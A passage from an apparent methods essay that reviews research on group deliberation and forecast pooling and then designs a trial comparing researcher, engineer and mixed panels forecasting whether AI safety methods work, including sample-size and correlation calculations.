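Persuasion by the sceptics explains only part of the five-point fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had recently reacted to AI. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, expects that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes will close only about 5% of the gap.

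Researchers and engineers who disagree about a safety method are better placed to resolve their disagreement than the participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. The sceptics in that study put little weight on long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, and a laboratory can often demonstrate a safety method within weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so ordinary staff would probably start closer together.

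When discussion doesn't bring forecasts closer together, the choice of pooling rule matters more. The mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging their log odds gives 1.7%. An organiser who chose between these rules after seeing the outcomes could make a panel look much better or worse.

#### Better forecasts or just more similar ones

Discussion can also bring forecasts closer together without making them more accurate. *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* (Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan, 2021) tested this with 193 people and eight real geopolitical questions. Participants answered each question first without doing any research, then after searching the web, and finally after an online chat. In the chat, each group had to agree on one forecast, and each member also gave a private one. The table shows the typical individual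 Brier score at each stage, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| First guess | 0.109 |
| After searching the web | 0.118 |
| Private forecast after the chat | 0.075 |
| Forecast agreed by the group | 0.059 |

Searching alone didn't help, but talking cut the error by more than a third, and people's forecasts became more alike afterward. However, no comparison group spent the same time thinking alone, and most of the eight events didn't happen, so people who simply came to doubt every event after talking would have scored well.

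Pescetelli and colleagues also randomly assigned about half of the participants to groups of about five or about 25, whose members were either similar or different on 29 traits, such as age, politics and occupation. Pooling several small groups that didn't communicate with each other gave better forecasts than one large group, probably because a shared mistake stayed within one group. This is a reason to split a panel of twelve into three groups of four that don't talk to each other. Variety helped the large groups but not the small ones, which is weak evidence for mixing because the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and there was only one large group of each kind.

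In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that whether influence helped or harmed also depended on the combination of how spread out people's first estimates were and how far a few people dominated the exchange. Collecting private forecasts before the discussion lets the organiser check whether it helped.

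#### Exchanging reasons instead of numbers

What people talk about seems to matter as well. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, had groups of four discuss half of a set of estimation questions. When people answered all the questions again alone, they improved much more on those they had discussed. A second experiment randomly assigned 60 groups either to break each problem into parts or to combine their first estimates. The groups that broke problems into parts were more accurate.

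These were general-knowledge questions about quantities, so the result may not carry over to safety methods, but breaking a question into parts would suit a mixed panel. Suppose a method has a 70% chance of working on the full-size model. If it works, it has a 60% chance of coping with real traffic, and if it does both, an 80% chance of still being switched on after a month. Its overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. Researchers may know most about whether the method will work on the full-size model, and engineers about whether it will stay switched on. Averaging their overall forecasts would hide which part each group understood.

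Experiments with AI models give some support to discussion in mixed groups. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 settled questions to groups of three models. After reading each other's forecasts and reasons, groups of three different models improved their Brier score from 0.162 to 0.153. Groups of three copies of one model went from 0.171 to 0.177, a change that could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of group was clear only when every model had the same background information. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three models rated research papers, and their agreed ratings matched human experts' verdicts better than the average of their first ratings did.

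### The comparison and the pooling rule

A trial needs a panel of twelve researchers, a panel of twelve engineers and a mixed panel with six of each. The organiser recruits 18 people from each profession and randomly assigns them to the panels. All three panels get the same amount of discussion.

Panels' scores are hard to compare if the panels don't all answer the same questions. In the AI experiment, before discussion and with the same information, groups made up only of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a log loss of 0.437, compared with 0.501 for the mixed groups (lower is better). But the Sonnet groups answered only a third of the questions, which may have been easier, so their better score may not mean that the best single type of forecaster beats a mixed group.

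The organiser should register the pooling rule and the main measure before collecting any forecasts. Equal weight per profession is a sensible default because, with few settled questions, estimated weights rarely improve the forecast enough to justify the extra work. The result can differ from equal weight per person when people skip questions. If six researchers average 70% and only two engineers answer, averaging 30%, the mean over people is 60% and the mean over professions is 50%. The registration should also set a minimum number of answers per profession.

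With only twelve people per panel, one exceptional engineer could decide the result. The organiser can easily check for this by forming thousands of imaginary panels from the 36 people's private first forecasts and seeing how often the mixed ones win. This doesn't work for the second forecasts, because they depend on who talked to whom.

### How many questions the trial needs

On each question, the organiser subtracts the mixed panel's Brier score from the single-type panel's. If these differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true average gain is $\delta$, the number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% two-sided test, is

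$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

| Standard deviation of the differences | Gain of 0.02 | Gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 196 |
| 0.10 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.20 | 784 | 3,136 |

A standard deviation of 0.10 is a reasonable starting assumption. Schneider and Schramm found values between 0.05 and 0.12 when they compared the same groups of models before and after discussion. Panels made up of different people could differ more. Algebra gives another way to judge the figure. If the single-type panel says $p$ and the mixed panel says $q$, the difference in their scores is

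$$(p-y)^2-(q-y)^2 = (p-q)(p+q-2y).$$

If two forecasts are 10 points apart and centred on 50%, their Brier scores differ by 0.10, and the outcome determines which is better. The assumption therefore fits panels that usually differ by about 10 points. If they differ by exactly that much, the mixed panel gains 0.02 on average only if it is about 5 points from the true probability and the single-type panel is about 15 points away, which would be a large improvement. In the earlier invented example with noisier engineers, an equal mix improved on the researchers' Brier score by only 0.001, which would take tens of thousands of questions to detect.

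Even if a trial with 196 questions found a gain of zero, it would rule out a true gain of 0.02, because its 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.014 either side of zero. But the mixed panel must beat both single-type panels, and an 80% chance of detecting both gains could require up to about 260 questions.

Forecasting alone would take each person 49 hours, or about 1,760 hours for all 36 people, if each of the 196 questions takes ten minutes for the first forecast and five for the revision.

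#### Questions that are not independent

The formula counts independent questions, and ten questions about one method are not independent. If the engineers know that the test environment lacks a tool, the mixed panel may beat the researchers on all ten for the same reason. With $m$ questions on each method and a correlation of $r$ between the score differences on two questions about the same method, $N$ questions are worth

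$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones, the same formula that applies to correlated forecasters. With ten questions on each of 20 methods and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 questions are worth only 71. More questions about the same 20 methods could never bring this above 100. Reaching 196 would take 55 methods with ten questions each, and at least 40 methods however many questions each one had.

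Questions about different methods can also have related answers if the laboratory tests those methods on the same model, because a model that is unusually hard to change would make every method look weak. To allow for this, the organiser can calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole methods and whole models instead of single questions. The safest design has many methods, several models and only a few questions on each pairing of method and model.

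### Using existing forecasting platforms

Social scientists already use the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect forecasts before results are known. Researchers post a study and other people predict its results. The platform now lists 150 studies and more than 76,000 predictions. BITSS, a research-transparency programme at Berkeley, built it with the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt, and compares it to the registries where scientists record their hypotheses in advance. Nicholas Otis, a Berkeley doctoral student, points out that early forecasts prevent people from claiming they knew the result all along. They can also help researchers publish null results by showing that experts expected something else.

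*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. Some people were consistently more accurate across studies, and a panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than others, which is a reason to pay forecasters and keep the same people for the whole trial. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. The scientists in *SciPredict*, however, could tell which of their own predictions to trust, so an organiser should check self-rated confidence on settled questions before using it as a weight.

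A laboratory that does not want to describe an unreleased safeguard on a public website could deposit its questions, pooling rule and forecasts with an outside organisation before testing begins, and publish them later. Getting enough methods would be harder. The platform collected its 100 projects between 2020 and 2024, about 25 a year. At that rate, a trial that needed 196 unrelated methods would take about eight years, unless several laboratories pooled their questions.
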